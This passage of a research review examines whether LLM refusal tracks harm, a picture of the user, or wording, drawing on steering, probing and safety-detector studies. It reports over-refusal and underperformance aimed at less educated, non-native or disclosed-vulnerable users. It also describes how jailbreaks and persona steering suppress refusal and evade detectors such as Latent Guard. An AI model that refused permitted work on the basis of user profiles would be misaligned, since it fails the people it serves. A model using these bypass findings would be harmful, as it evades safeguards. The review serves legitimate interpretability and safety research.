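Suppose both models compute the same score from the prompt. On these prompts, $B$ answered whatever $A$ refused. So if $\pi_{AB}$ is 0.8, $\pi_{BA}$ must be 0.2, and $\Pi$ is zero. If each model's score instead follows its own behaviour, both values could be 0.8, and $\Pi$ would be 0.6.

The link to behaviour had a typical value of 0.04 at the instruction token and 0.23 at the template token. For comparison, using the probability that a model's reply would open with a typical refusal word gave 0.45. At the template token, the link was almost absent in the first third of the network and strong in the last third. So the split that Zhao and colleagues reported seems to be real, and it holds across more models than they tested.

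A value near zero at the instruction token shows that the score there is largely independent of each model's own decision. It does not show that the score measures harm, since the models could be sensitive to the same words. One prompt from the study asked for four synonyms for "happy" that the user could "murder" in an essay's opening paragraph. The word "murder" made Llama-3-8B's score at the instruction token high enough to count as harmful, but the model still answered. Gemma-3-12B refused, and the word made its score high only at the template token.

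Gemma's refusal is hard to explain if refusal responds only to harm. So is any case where a model refuses a harmless request even though its activations at the instruction token place that request among harmless ones. If those activations are the model's estimate of harm, something else must have caused the refusal. The word-insertion results suggest a possible cause, because the push toward refusal from an irrelevant harm word also appeared late in the network and at the end of the prompt.

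### Asking the model whether a request is harmful

Zhao and colleagues derived a direction from each token. The harmfulness direction runs from the average harmless request to the average harmful one at the instruction token. The refusal direction comes from the template token, much as in the 2024 work by Arditi and colleagues. The two directions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2. Yet adding either one made Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 refuse harmless requests.

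Counting refusals therefore cannot distinguish the directions. Zhao and colleagues devised a task, reply inversion, in which a judgement of harm and a tendency to refuse would lead to opposite replies. They asked the model whether a user's request, such as one about making a cake, could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly", which normally opens a helpful reply, if the request could cause harm, and "No", which normally opens a refusal, if it could not.

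The Zhao and colleagues slides give these examples:

| The user wants to make | Without steering | After changing the harmfulness direction | After adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" |
| a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (direction subtracted) | "No" |

The bomb example is the more revealing of the two. Adding the refusal direction switched the model's answer to "No", which is wrong but is a common way to begin a refusal. If that direction represented harm, adding it should have made the model more certain that a bomb could cause harm. The harmfulness direction, by contrast, changed the answer as a change in estimated harm would.

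These examples also help answer the objection that the template token might track misjudged harm. If it did, adding its direction to the cake prompt should have made the model answer "Certainly".

A commenter on the forum LessWrong, jamies, asked what "refusal" meant in this experiment. A model that says "No" to a question about harm is answering the question, not declining to. On that reading, the refusal direction failed to produce a refusal when the task allowed another response, which might undermine the claim that it controls refusal at all.

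Zhao confirmed that the refusal rate in this task was the share of "No" answers and that the prompt had told the model to choose between two words. Zhao wrote that the "refusal direction" is named for what it does, and that it may work shallowly, by producing words that mean refusal in a given context. Without the instruction to choose between two words, the steered model might sometimes ignore the question and decline to answer, and sometimes reply with something like "No". Zhao left open whether models have a concept of declining or whether refusal is just producing certain words.

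That reply is a large concession about the refusal direction, but it does not weaken the harm view, which depends on the claim that the harmfulness direction changes the model's verdict on a request. The objection does not address that claim. If the refusal direction mostly promotes refusal words, finding out what activates it matters more, and estimated harm is an obvious candidate.

The main weakness of the reply-inversion result is that it has not transferred reliably to other models. In a similar test in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), adding a harm direction reversed 33 per cent of Qwen2.5-14B's verdicts. It reversed 23 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts at first, but none in a stricter repeat that compared it with a random direction of the same size. In that repeat, the harm direction pushed the answers toward "safe". The evidence that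 a harm direction controls a model's verdict is therefore decent for some models and unsettled for others.

### Using the harm representation as a detector

If a model represents harm separately from its decision to refuse, that representation might persist when a jailbreak prevents the refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high. The harmfulness signal also barely changed when they fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests. *HARC* (2026), which presents a later method for training the harmfulness and refusal directions to move together, describes jailbreaks as suppressing both before the reply begins, so the harmfulness signal probably does not persist under every attack.

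Zhao and colleagues turned the signal into a detector called Latent Guard. It compares a prompt's activations at the instruction token with the average harmful prompt and the average harmless prompt, layer by layer. As Mishra and colleagues set it out, the score is

$$\text{score} = \text{mean over all layers } \ell \text{ of } \left(s_\ell^{\text{harmful}} - s_\ell^{\text{harmless}}\right)$$

Here $s_\ell^{\text{harmful}}$ is the cosine similarity between the prompt's activations after layer $\ell$ and the harmful average at that layer, and $s_\ell^{\text{harmless}}$ is the similarity to the harmless average. The input embedding counts as layer 0. A prompt with an average similarity of 0.8 to the harmful examples and 0.7 to the harmless ones scores 0.1. Latent Guard flags any prompt that scores zero or more. It needs only about 100 examples of each kind and no further training of the model.

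Zhao and colleagues report that Latent Guard correctly classified 75 per cent of the harmful requests that had used persuasive arguments to get Qwen2 to comply. Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier from Meta with 8 billion parameters, correctly classified 17.8 per cent. The two were roughly comparable on other types of jailbreak. Latent Guard was also good at recognising harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused.

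Accuracy on harmful prompts means little without the number of false alarms, since a detector that flagged everything would score 100 per cent. Mishra and colleagues tested detectors on 2,248 requests, setting each one to flag as many harmless prompts as the model itself refused. They reworded the harmful requests with slang, persuasive arguments or jailbreaks, and added alarming words or jailbreak wrapping to the harmless ones. With false alarms matched, Latent Guard caught 23 per cent of the harmful requests, the models' own refusals caught 32 per cent and Llama Guard 3 caught 40 per cent.

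Latent Guard did particularly badly on requests wrapped in jailbreaks. The share of harmful requests it missed plus the share of harmless ones it flagged came to between 78 and 96 per cent, depending on the model. Random guessing would give 100 per cent, and Llama Guard 3 scored 50. When Mishra and colleagues applied Latent Guard at the template token instead, it caught 44 per cent of the harmful requests, but there it mostly tracked the model's inclination to refuse.

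This counts against Latent Guard as a safety tool and somewhat weakens the case that refusal responds to harm. If activations at the instruction token contained a robust estimate of harm, rewording should not change them this much. But Latent Guard uses a very simple readout, and a better one might recover more information about harm.

### Does refusal depend on harm or on morality more widely?

Models can distinguish right from wrong in many cases involving little danger, such as breaking a promise or keeping extra change a cashier gave by mistake. Refusal could depend on this wider moral judgement or only on harm. Reblitz-Richardson tested which, mainly in OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2.

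To locate moral content inside the model, Reblitz-Richardson compared its activations on moral and neutral versions of similar passages. For example, a driver stops to help a fallen cyclist in the moral version, and slows down and waits for the lights to change in the neutral one. The directions along which the activations differ define a moral subspace. Including more directions makes the subspace larger.

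Reblitz-Richardson also wrote pairs of requests with similar wording but opposite moral standing. One request might ask for a plan to embezzle an employer's money, and its partner for a plan to manage that money honestly. The experiment then used patching, which here means running the model on one request while copying in activations from its partner. Copying all the relevant activations shifted the model's state just before the reply, both along the refusal direction and along another direction that separates moral approval from disapproval.

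The last step was to limit the copying to the top $k$ directions of the moral subspace and measure how much of that shift remained:

$$R(k) = \frac{\text{shift when copying only } k \text{ moral directions}}{\text{shift when copying everything}}$$

If copying everything moved the state by 10 units along the refusal direction, and copying three moral directions moved it by 2.7, then $R(3)$ would be 0.27. Reblitz-Richardson calculated this ratio separately for refusal and for moral judgement.

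| Moral directions copied | Share of the refusal shift | Share of the judgement shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 |

Copying more moral directions kept increasing the effect on judgement, but the effect on refusal levelled off after three. Copying a single harm direction reproduced 0.33 of the refusal shift, more than all 16 moral directions together. Copying random directions had almost no effect. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on harm and on little of the wider moral content the model represents.

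The claim about wider morality is better supported than the claim about harm. A single harm direction reproduced only a third of the refusal shift, so something else caused most of the shift. The cause could be a richer representation of harm, with different directions for fraud and for poison, or it could be wording, since the paired requests differ in words such as "embezzle" and "honestly" as well as in what they ask for.

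The sample was also small, with 23 pairs in the original run and 19 in a replication. The levelling-off appeared in both sets, but the replication was inconclusive on its own. One overall estimate of the gap between judgement and refusal was 0.21, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.07 to 0.39, so there may be no gap. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that about 140 pairs would settle the matter. The experiment also measured movement along internal directions rather than actual refusals. OLMo-3 rarely refuses requests of this kind. On a separate set graded by how bad the user's intent was, it refused only about 17 per cent of the worst requests.

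Reblitz-Richardson ran the full causal test only on OLMo-3, and a narrower check on Llama-3.1-8B gave a different result. Patching the moral subspace at one layer reproduced 0.85 of the refusal shift and 0.79 of the judgement shift, while patching harm alone reproduced 0.59 of the refusal shift. Refusal in Llama therefore appears to draw on moral content broadly. Removing Llama's refusal direction also lowered the model's accuracy on moral questions from 75 to 60 per cent, while removing random directions made almost no difference. In OLMo-3, removing the refusal direction left moral judgement nearly unchanged. The result for Qwen2.5-7B fell in between and was too uncertain to classify.

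The disagreement between models counts against any general claim that refusal depends on harm alone. It counts less against the broader view that refusal follows a judgement about the request, because a moral assessment of embezzlement is also such a judgement. Neither result required the models to represent anything about the user.

Reblitz-Richardson tested more directly whether such a judgement matters by inserting arguments into the reasoning of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that reasons in text before it replies. An argument that a benign request would assist a harmful act made the model refuse in 7 of 7 cases. An argument that a harmful request was benign made it comply in 6 of 10 cases, and in 5 of 10 when repeated.

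Refusal seems to follow a judgement of harm here, but the inserted text did more than change that judgement. The sample argument for refusing ends with the conclusion that it is safe to decline, so the model may have followed that conclusion. The sample argument for complying describes the user as "an authorized safety auditor". This is a claim about who is asking, so an answer that depends on it is hard to attribute to the request alone.

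### When the same request is safe for one person and dangerous for another

The harm in answering the question about how long a healthy adult can go without food depends on who is asking. The answer is trivia to a curious reader, but a fifteen-year-old who hasn't eaten since Sunday may use it to plan a longer fast. No score that the model assigns to the question alone can be right for both people.

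When the fact and the question are in the same message, the model could still judge the harm from the whole message, with no separate representation of the person. This explanation is less convincing when the user mentioned the fast twenty messages ago and now asks about food in general terms, because the model would have to recover that fact and apply it to a question that looks harmless.

The existing harm directions may also miss danger to the user. The standard examples behind Latent Guard come largely from collections of misuse requests, and Reblitz-Richardson's example pairs involve fraud and poison. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions varied more across risk categories than refusal directions did. A direction learnt from bomb-making and theft might therefore respond weakly, or not at all, to a teenager asking about fasting. Neither team kept a request fixed while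 changing who was asking, so their results cannot show whether a model that refuses the fifteen-year-old does so because it now represents the question as harmful or because it represents the user as at risk.

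## The case that refusal depends on a picture of the user

The user view requires that a model's picture of the person asking affects whether it refuses. There is good evidence that chat models form such pictures and that some of their answers depend on them. The evidence on refusal is more limited, and most of it concerns traits such as education or politics, which are not vulnerabilities in themselves.

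### Reading the user from activations

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked inside Llama-2-Chat-13B for representations of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.

Training the probes required conversations labelled with facts about the user. No suitable collection existed, so GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 generated 13,900 conversations from instructions that specified an attribute, for example that the user was male, and asked for the conversation to reflect it. When GPT-4 guessed the attributes from the text, it matched the intended label in 88 per cent of the age conversations, 93 per cent of the gender ones and 95 per cent of the socioeconomic ones, but it often could not tell how educated a user was meant to be.

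The team trained two sets of probes. For the reading probes, they added a sentence in the chatbot's voice, such as "I think the age of this user is", and took the activations at its last token. For the control probes, they took the activations at the end of the user's last message.

They then used each probe's weights as a steering vector while the model answered 30 questions per attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The model answered each question twice, steered towards two contrasting users, such as an adolescent and an older adult. Steering succeeded if GPT-4 could match each answer to its intended user, which it would do about half the time by guessing.

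| Attribute | Accuracy, reading probe (%) | Accuracy, control probe (%) | Steering success, reading probe (%) | Steering success, control probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98 | 96 | 90 | 100 |
| Gender | 94 | 91 | 80 | 93 |
| Education | 96 | 93 | 87 | 100 |
| Socioeconomic status | 97 | 95 | 93 | 97 |

The control probes are more relevant to the view that refusal depends on a picture of the user. The sentence added for the reading probes practically prompts the model to infer the user's age, so those probes may detect an inference the model would not otherwise have made. Control probes read the model's internal state as it prepares an ordinary reply. They were slightly less accurate than the reading probes but better at steering, which also suggests that the most decodable pattern isn't necessarily the one the model uses.

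None of the 30 questions per attribute tested refusal, but one answer came close to a non-answer. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model suggested both direct and connecting flights. After Chen and colleagues steered it towards a user of low socioeconomic status, it said that there were no direct flights. The user would have received less information, and the answer contained no stock refusal phrase that would have revealed this.

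### Stated and inferred traits

A user can tell a model that they are fifteen, or the model can infer it from a mention of homework. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) points out that the conversations used to train the Llama 2 probes contain both kinds of evidence. The models that wrote these conversations conveyed users' traits mostly through stereotypes, so it is unclear what the probes learnt to detect.

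Neplenbroek and colleagues created 14,000 conversations that varied what simulated users said about themselves separately from what they asked about. Each user either stated a trait in the introduction ("Hello I am a 16-year-old") or stated none. The user then asked for advice over six rounds, about either neutral things such as bread or things stereotypically associated with some group. The researchers trained probes on the introductions alone and applied them later in the conversation, in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

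In Llama, the probes still identified stated traits more than 90 per cent of the time after six rounds. In OLMo, accuracy for age fell to 67 per cent. These results are relevant to the train timetable test, because a user representation should persist when the subject changes. But this experiment also added the sentence about the model's impression of the user before reading the activations. A transformer can attend to earlier messages whenever they become relevant, so the result shows that the model could retrieve the user's age, but not that the age was active while the model discussed something else.

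When users did not state their identity, all three models inferred it from stereotypes, especially gender and race. Some inferences overrode what the user had said. For example, Gemma inferred that a man who asked about clothing design was a woman. Neplenbroek and colleagues could steer the models back towards the stated identity. If vulnerability works in the same way, a model could treat an adult as a child because of the adult's hobbies, or fail to recognise a child whose hobbies are more typical of adults.

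The traits a model infers about a user can also affect what it does. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) studied film recommendations in five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Cues such as a Kwanzaa celebration or a question about playground games shifted the recommendations, and an internal signal tracked the shift. Removing that signal worked at least as well as telling the model to ignore demographics. Film recommendations are very different from refusals, but the claim that refusal depends on a picture of the user requires this kind of causal link.

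### From the picture to the refusal

Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) found in *Who's asking?* that whether a safety-trained model gives out harmful information depends significantly on the user persona, meaning who the model takes the user to be. They also found that steering this persona internally bypassed safeguards more effectively than describing it in the prompt.

*User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, divides the user persona into knowledge, intent, emotion and belief, each with context-dependent subcategories. Earlier work on the internal mechanism typically treated a persona as one direction in the activations. The paper reports that personas occupy coherent, low-dimensional subspaces and do not collapse into one generic "user" direction.

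If perpendicular vectors $u_1, \dots, u_k$ of length one define a subspace, the part of an activation vector $h$ that lies in it is

$$P(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} (h \cdot u_i)\, u_i$$

Suppose $u_1$ tracks anger and $u_2$ tracks fear. An angry user might have the coordinates $(3, 0)$ and a frightened one $(0, 3)$. A study that measured only a single direction halfway between the two would give both users the same score, about 2.1, even though a model might well refuse one and answer the other.

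Positions along directions in these subspaces predicted which prompts the model would refuse, and intervening along those directions changed the user profile the model inferred. These findings make it plausible that refusal uses the profile. But a prompt that suggests malicious intent also suggests a harmful request, so the profile could predict refusal even if the model relied only on its estimate of harm. To rule this out, an experiment would have to show that changing the profile while keeping the prompt fixed changes refusal.

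The four categories also fit vulnerability poorly. Intent concerns what the user might do with an answer, which the harm view can account for. Emotion is closer, and *EmoRSS* (2026) examines emotional wording as a cause of over-refusal in its own right. But a user can be furious without being at risk, and the fifteen-year-old who hasn't eaten since Sunday is at risk but expresses no emotion. Youth and illness are not obviously forms of knowledge, intent, emotion or belief.

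### Different users, different refusal rates

If a model refuses one user and answers another who makes the same request, the request alone cannot explain the difference. In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) tested whether GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT, does this. They opened each chat with a short autobiography, then made a request that the model refused only some of the time.

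The user's politics had the clearest effect. GPT-3.5 refused 76 per cent of right-leaning requests from liberal users and 44 per cent of the same requests from conservatives. It refused 68 per cent of left-leaning requests from conservatives and 40 per cent from liberals. The model seems to have refused to argue for positions the user would probably dislike, which has little to do with protecting anyone.

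To find out whether the model also inferred politics from other information, Li and colleagues listed each user's refusal rates across all the requests. They then compared that list, $r_q$, with the average lists for openly conservative and openly liberal users:

$$\text{conservatism of } q = \rho(r_q, \bar{r}_{\text{conservative}}) - \rho(r_q, \bar{r}_{\text{liberal}})$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between two lists. A user whose refusals correlate 0.7 with the conservative list and 0.5 with the liberal one scores 0.2. Supporters of American football teams tended to score higher when the team's fans were more conservative (a correlation of 0.42 across teams). The autobiographies could also mention where the person came from, so the team may not have been the only clue.

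The simulated user's age affected how GPT-3.5 refused. Users aged 13 to 17 received the fewest stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". The model more often changed the subject or gently redirected them. A count of explicit refusals would therefore understate how often minors went without an answer.

Age also affected how often the model refused requests for dangerous or illegal information, and it refused the oldest users least often. This result is less secure because each group had only five autobiographies. Refusal rates on these requests also differed significantly between two sets of autobiographies written for the same ethnic group, so incidental details in the texts could explain some of the apparent effect of age. GPT-3.5 is also a closed system, and a separate filter may produce some of the refusals.

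Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, used questions that a model had no obvious reason to refuse. They gave three models 1,000 science exam questions and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, each preceded by a short biography of the user. They counted a refusal whenever the model chose none of the offered answers, so their refusal figures include other non-answers.

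| Model | Refusals with no biography (%) | Refusals for less educated, non-native speakers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus (2024 version) | 3.61 | almost 11 |
| GPT-4 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.95 | 1.83 |

Claude refused these users about three times as often as it refused someone with no biography. The other two models refused them slightly less often, so this is a finding about Claude, not chat models in general. No one seems to have directly replicated the study on newer models, although later studies have adapted its method.

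Claude gave reasons for some of its refusals, saying in one that the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village" and that it did not want to mislead the user. This reads like a judgement about what the user knows, combined with a misplaced wish to protect them. Other refusals look more like suspicion. Claude declined to answer questions on nuclear power, weapons and drugs for less educated users from Iran or Russia, though it also declined questions on anatomy and women's health. The stated reason may not be the real cause, and there may be more than one mechanism.

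The "vulnerable users" in the title are people at a social disadvantage. A limited education does not make the answer to a science question more dangerous to the person who asked it. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also acknowledge that their biographies, most written by a language model, tend towards caricature and may exaggerate the effects.

### Personas that do not describe the user

Some research on "personas" and refusal concerns the model or a third party rather than the user. Zhong and Li suppressed refusal with a compliant persona that represented the model's own character. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used personas of third parties whose opinions the model had to predict. They asked the model, for instance, whether a Black person would classify a text as offensive.

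The team tested 15 personas on 16 open models and counted replies that opened with a stock refusal. Llama-2-13B refused 87 per cent of the prompts about offensiveness, while Llama-3.2-3B refused 0.1 per cent. Refusal rates depended most on the model, then on the task, then on the persona. Across models and tasks, the average refusal rate was 14.7 per cent for a Black persona, 12.3 per cent for a White one and 4.2 per cent for an able-bodied one.

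A picture of the user can hardly explain these differences, because the prompts gave no information about the user. The names of some groups seem to raise refusal rates wherever they appear, at least near sensitive content, which fits the word view better. This complicates the studies that use biographies. If a model refuses more often after "I am a Black woman", some of the increase may come from the mention of race rather than a belief about who is asking. One control would be to apply the same description to someone else, such as the user's neighbour, and count only the refusals above that baseline.

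### A trait that makes no difference

A model may also detect a trait without acting on it. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) had GPT-4 rewrite each of 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in two styles. One was direct, and the other had more hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), warm adjectives and uses of "we", all of which linguists have found to be more common among women. The researchers also told the model to sign off with a name typical of men or of women.

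Requests in the style associated with women got plainer and less formal replies, but the sign-off name had virtually no effect on any measure. Even so, a probe on Llama-3.2-3B's activations correctly classified the name as a man's or a woman's 72 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The same method identified the style with 99 per cent accuracy.

The simplest reading is that the model encoded the name's gender but didn't use it to write the reply. However, the study's default model for outputs was GPT-4, so the missing effect and the successful probe may come from different models. The probe's accuracy of 72 per cent is also modest, and the name on an email need not belong to the user. Van Koevering and Field also did not measure refusal.

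The study suggests an alternative to the view that refusal depends on a picture of the user. How people wrote affected the replies more than an explicit clue to their gender did. A model could similarly respond to the way teenagers tend to write, without using a representation of the writer's age to decide whether to refuse.

### Trust in the user and danger to the user

Most of the evidence that ties refusal to the user concerns trust or politics, not vulnerability. Trust depends on whether the user seems honest and likely to use an answer well, while vulnerability depends on what the answer could do to that user. A user can seem trustworthy, which favors answering, and still be vulnerable, which favors refusing. A nurse who asks about dangerous doses of a painkiller has a credible professional reason. If the nurse adds that life no longer seems worth living, that reason is still credible,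 but the answer becomes far more dangerous. The fifteen-year-old may be honest and mean no harm to anyone, so distrust would be a poor explanation for a refusal.

*Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) is the closest test of vulnerability so far. It used AgentHarm, a set of 176 tasks that a model carries out in several steps with tools such as web search. Each task has a harmful version and a benign one. Yildirim ran the tasks with no biography, with a short biography of a project coordinator who likes films and travel, and with the same biography plus the sentence "I have a mental health condition."

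The table gives refusal rates on the benign tasks for three models from Anthropic.

| Model | No biography (%) | Ordinary biography (%) | Biography plus disclosure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27.8 | 38.1 | 46.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.3 | 27.8 | 32.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4 | 13.1 | 15.9 |

Only a comparison of the last two columns isolates the effect of the disclosure. For Opus 4.5, the extra sentence raised refusal by 8 points, or about 14 of the 176 tasks. But the harmless details about work and hobbies had already raised it by 10 points. A biography of any kind seems to make these models more cautious. Studies that compare a vulnerable user with no user description, as in the 2024 figures for Claude, therefore tend to overstate the effect of the vulnerability.

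On the harmful tasks, the disclosure raised refusal from 53 to 59 per cent in GPT 5.2 and from 57 to 62 per cent in DeepSeek 3.2, but GPT 5-mini refused slightly less. The disclosure's effects were modest overall, and some lost statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. They were also fragile, since DeepSeek 3.2 refused none of the harmful tasks when a simple jailbreak was added, whatever the biography contained.

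Yildirim suggests that the models may treat the disclosure as a sign of vulnerability and apply stricter safeguards. That explanation would support the user view, but the experiment fits others about as well. A safety filter could be reacting to the phrase "mental health" as a lexical cue. The models could also have learned the common prejudice that people with mental illness are dangerous, and refuse because they treat the user as less trustworthy. The rise in refusal on harmful tasks fits prejudice at least as well as protection, since a task that threatens other people does not obviously become worse because the user is unwell.

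A small follow-up on three models replaced the mental health disclosure with one about a physical disability or a chronic health condition, and neither consistently reproduced the effect. So the models were not simply reacting to any sentence about health. They may still have been reacting to stigma rather than vulnerability, because mental and physical conditions differ in both stigma and risk. The mental health disclosure was also too vague to make any particular answer more dangerous. Someone with a mental health condition can usually book a trip or organise files as safely as anyone else, so a model that tracked danger to the user would have little reason to refuse such tasks.

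No published study appears to isolate vulnerability as a cause of refusal. Such a study would have to vary how dangerous an answer is to the person asking, while keeping trust, wording and the request itself as constant as possible, and then show that a representation of that person mediates the effect on refusal.

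## Do probes detect more than the wording?

The evidence for both the harm view and the user view includes probes that predict harm, or facts about the user, from a model's activations, often with accuracies above 90 per cent. An advocate of the word view would expect the same accuracies. If harmful requests mention bombs and teenagers mention homework, the different words produce different activations. A probe can use that difference even if the model has no estimate of harm and no representation of the user. High accuracy therefore supports the harm and user views only to the extent that it exceeds what a probe could achieve from the words alone.

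### Floors, ceilings and headroom

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading every probe score against two reference points. The floor is the score that a classifier can reach from a simple description of the input, such as counts of its words. The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. Garg calls the gap between them headroom, and rescales the probe's score by it:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

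Suppose two probes are each 90 per cent accurate, and the ceiling for both is 100 per cent. If word counts reach 60 per cent on the first probe's data, $U$ is 30/40, or 0.75. If they reach 88 per cent on the second probe's data, $U$ is 2/12, or about 0.17. A negative $U$ means the probe did worse than the word counts.

The text of a conversation contains everything the user has told the model, but the floor measures only what a simple classifier can learn from the probe's training examples. A probe that beats the floor has benefited from something the model added, either knowledge from its training or computation on the input.

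Headroom can disappear when simple features nearly reveal the answer, which raises the floor towards the ceiling. This happens, for example, if every fifteen-year-old in the data states their age. Headroom can also disappear when even the full text reveals little, for example if a fifteen-year-old and a fifty-year-old ask the same question about trains, because this lowers the ceiling towards the floor.

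A probe's score can fall because the ceiling has fallen, even when the representation is sound. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies, and probed them for a quantity that this task requires. On a different kind of data, the probe's $R^2$ (the share of variation it predicts) dropped from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also dropped, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the new data contained less information about the quantity. $U$ rose from 0.78 to 0.82.

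Some well-known probes pass this test easily. One set learnt to tell true statements from false ones using comparisons of numbers. Word features alone reach 97 to 99 per cent accuracy on such comparisons, so high accuracy there would prove little. But the same probes scored 97 per cent on Spanish–English translations, where word features learnt from the number comparisons scored 49 per cent, no better than guessing. Other probes pass only in some cases. Llama-2's activations predict where places are in the world far better than the spelling of their names does. But for places within New York City, spelling does about as well as the larger Llama-2 model's activations and better than the smaller model's, perhaps because the names contain boroughs and street numbers.

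### User probes against word counts

Garg applied the same test to the user-attribute probes that Chen and colleagues trained on Llama-2-Chat-13B. The floor came from a linear classifier that used single words, word pairs and runs of two to four characters, without a language model. The last column gives the floor when Garg trained this classifier on the conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on those written by Llama 2.

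| Attribute | Floor, % (95% interval) | Reading probe, % | Control probe, % | Floor across sources, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98 (97–99) | 98 | 96 | 88 |
| Gender | 92 (89–94) | 94 | 91 | 76 |
| Education | 97 (96–98) | 96 | 93 | no data |
| Socioeconomic status | 96 (95–98) | 97 | 95 | 90 |

Every reading probe falls within the floor's interval, and every control probe falls below the floor. The user's messages alone give almost the same floor as the whole conversation, so the clues are in the simulated user's messages. The floor drops by 6 to 16 points when the classifier moves from one source to the other, so part of it reflects the style of the model that wrote the conversations.

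Garg advises against reading much into $U$ here. Calculating $U$ involves dividing by the headroom, so a small difference looks large when the headroom is small. For education, the control probe scores about four points below the floor and the headroom is only about three points, so $U$ is −1.17.

The result removes a piece of evidence for the user view but is not evidence against it. By design, the wording of the simulated conversations reveals the user's attribute. Garg concludes that the accuracies can neither establish nor rule out an internal user model, and that a real test needs conversations whose wording does not reveal the attribute. A simpler first step would be to train probes on GPT-3.5's conversations and test them on Llama 2's. If they identified gender well above the 76 per cent floor, they would be detecting something that the word counts could not.

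In the same study, the control probes were less accurate classifiers than word counts, but steering with them still changed the model's answers as intended. The probes' directions can therefore affect the model's answers, but this does not show that the model relies on them in ordinary conversations.

### Training on one kind of clue and testing on another

Neplenbroek and colleagues (2025) trained probes only on users' introductions, some of which stated a race, and tested them on conversations that never mentioned one. A word-count classifier trained on the same introductions would have been of little use, because they shared few relevant words with the test conversations. In Gemma, the probe labelled the user Asian in 7.4 per cent of conversations about neutral topics and in 98.8 per cent of conversations about things stereotypically associated with Asian people, such as miso soup.

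This is better evidence of a user representation than high accuracy on conversations like those in the training set. However, in Llama the same label rose only from 0 to 24.6 per cent. The sentence the researchers added before reading the activations may also have prompted the association. And any model learns to associate miso soup with Asia, so the probe could have detected the topic rather than a belief about the user.

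Real conversations give a much weaker signal. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) used about 34,500 conversations from two collections whose participants had reported their age, gender, education and other traits. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B generally did better than guessing randomly or always choosing the most common group, but only slightly and only in some later layers. F1 scores combine how many members of a group a probe finds with how often its labels are right. The best were about 40 out of 100 with all groups included, and about 70 with two groups of equal size, where guessing would score about 50.

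The probes may have scored poorly because the conversations contained little information about the users' traits. Someone who asks for café recommendations, for example, reveals little about their education. Kimi K2.6, a far larger model, also struggled when the researchers asked it to guess the participants' traits. It did better than always guessing the most common group only for gender and English proficiency. The probes' poor results are therefore weak evidence that the smaller models lack a user representation. But they suggest that near-perfect accuracy on synthetic conversations is a poor guide to what a model can infer from ordinary ones.

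The same study tested whether demographic traits or conversation topics better predicted the models' advice on matters such as salaries and benefits. Gemma's salary recommendations for two users differed by about $1,500 on average when the users had discussed the same topic, and by about $1,680 when they had discussed different topics. Whether the users belonged to the same demographic group changed either figure by at most $14. None of this advice involved refusal, but the result fits the word view, under which models may react more to what people write about than to who they are.

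### Probes for harmful requests

Probes for harm face the same objection. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe learnt to separate one collection of harmful prompts from one of ordinary prompts. Accuracy was above 98 per cent on new prompts from the same two collections.

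The probes missed most of the harmful prompts in collections they were not trained on. Those trained on one of two harmful collections identified at most 44 per cent of the prompts in AdvBench and 31 per cent of those in HarmBench, two standard sets of harmful requests. A probe on the largest Gemma model identified none of the HarmBench prompts. The probes labelled most unfamiliar prompts harmless, whether or not they were, so they were still right about 79 to 95 per cent of the ordinary prompts from a new collection.

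When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether AdvBench and HarmBench prompts were harmful, the models were right 96.5 to 99.8 per cent of the time. The harm was therefore easy to recognise from the text, so harder prompts cannot explain the collapse.

The team tested how much of the probes' original success required a language model by training a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up the evidence from each word or short phrase without considering how they fit together. It scored between 84 and 100 per cent, and usually above 95, on prompts from the collections it was trained on. In three of the models, probes on the first layer, where little processing has taken place, scored 94 to 98 per cent. These scores left almost no room for probes to do better by detecting a representation of harm.

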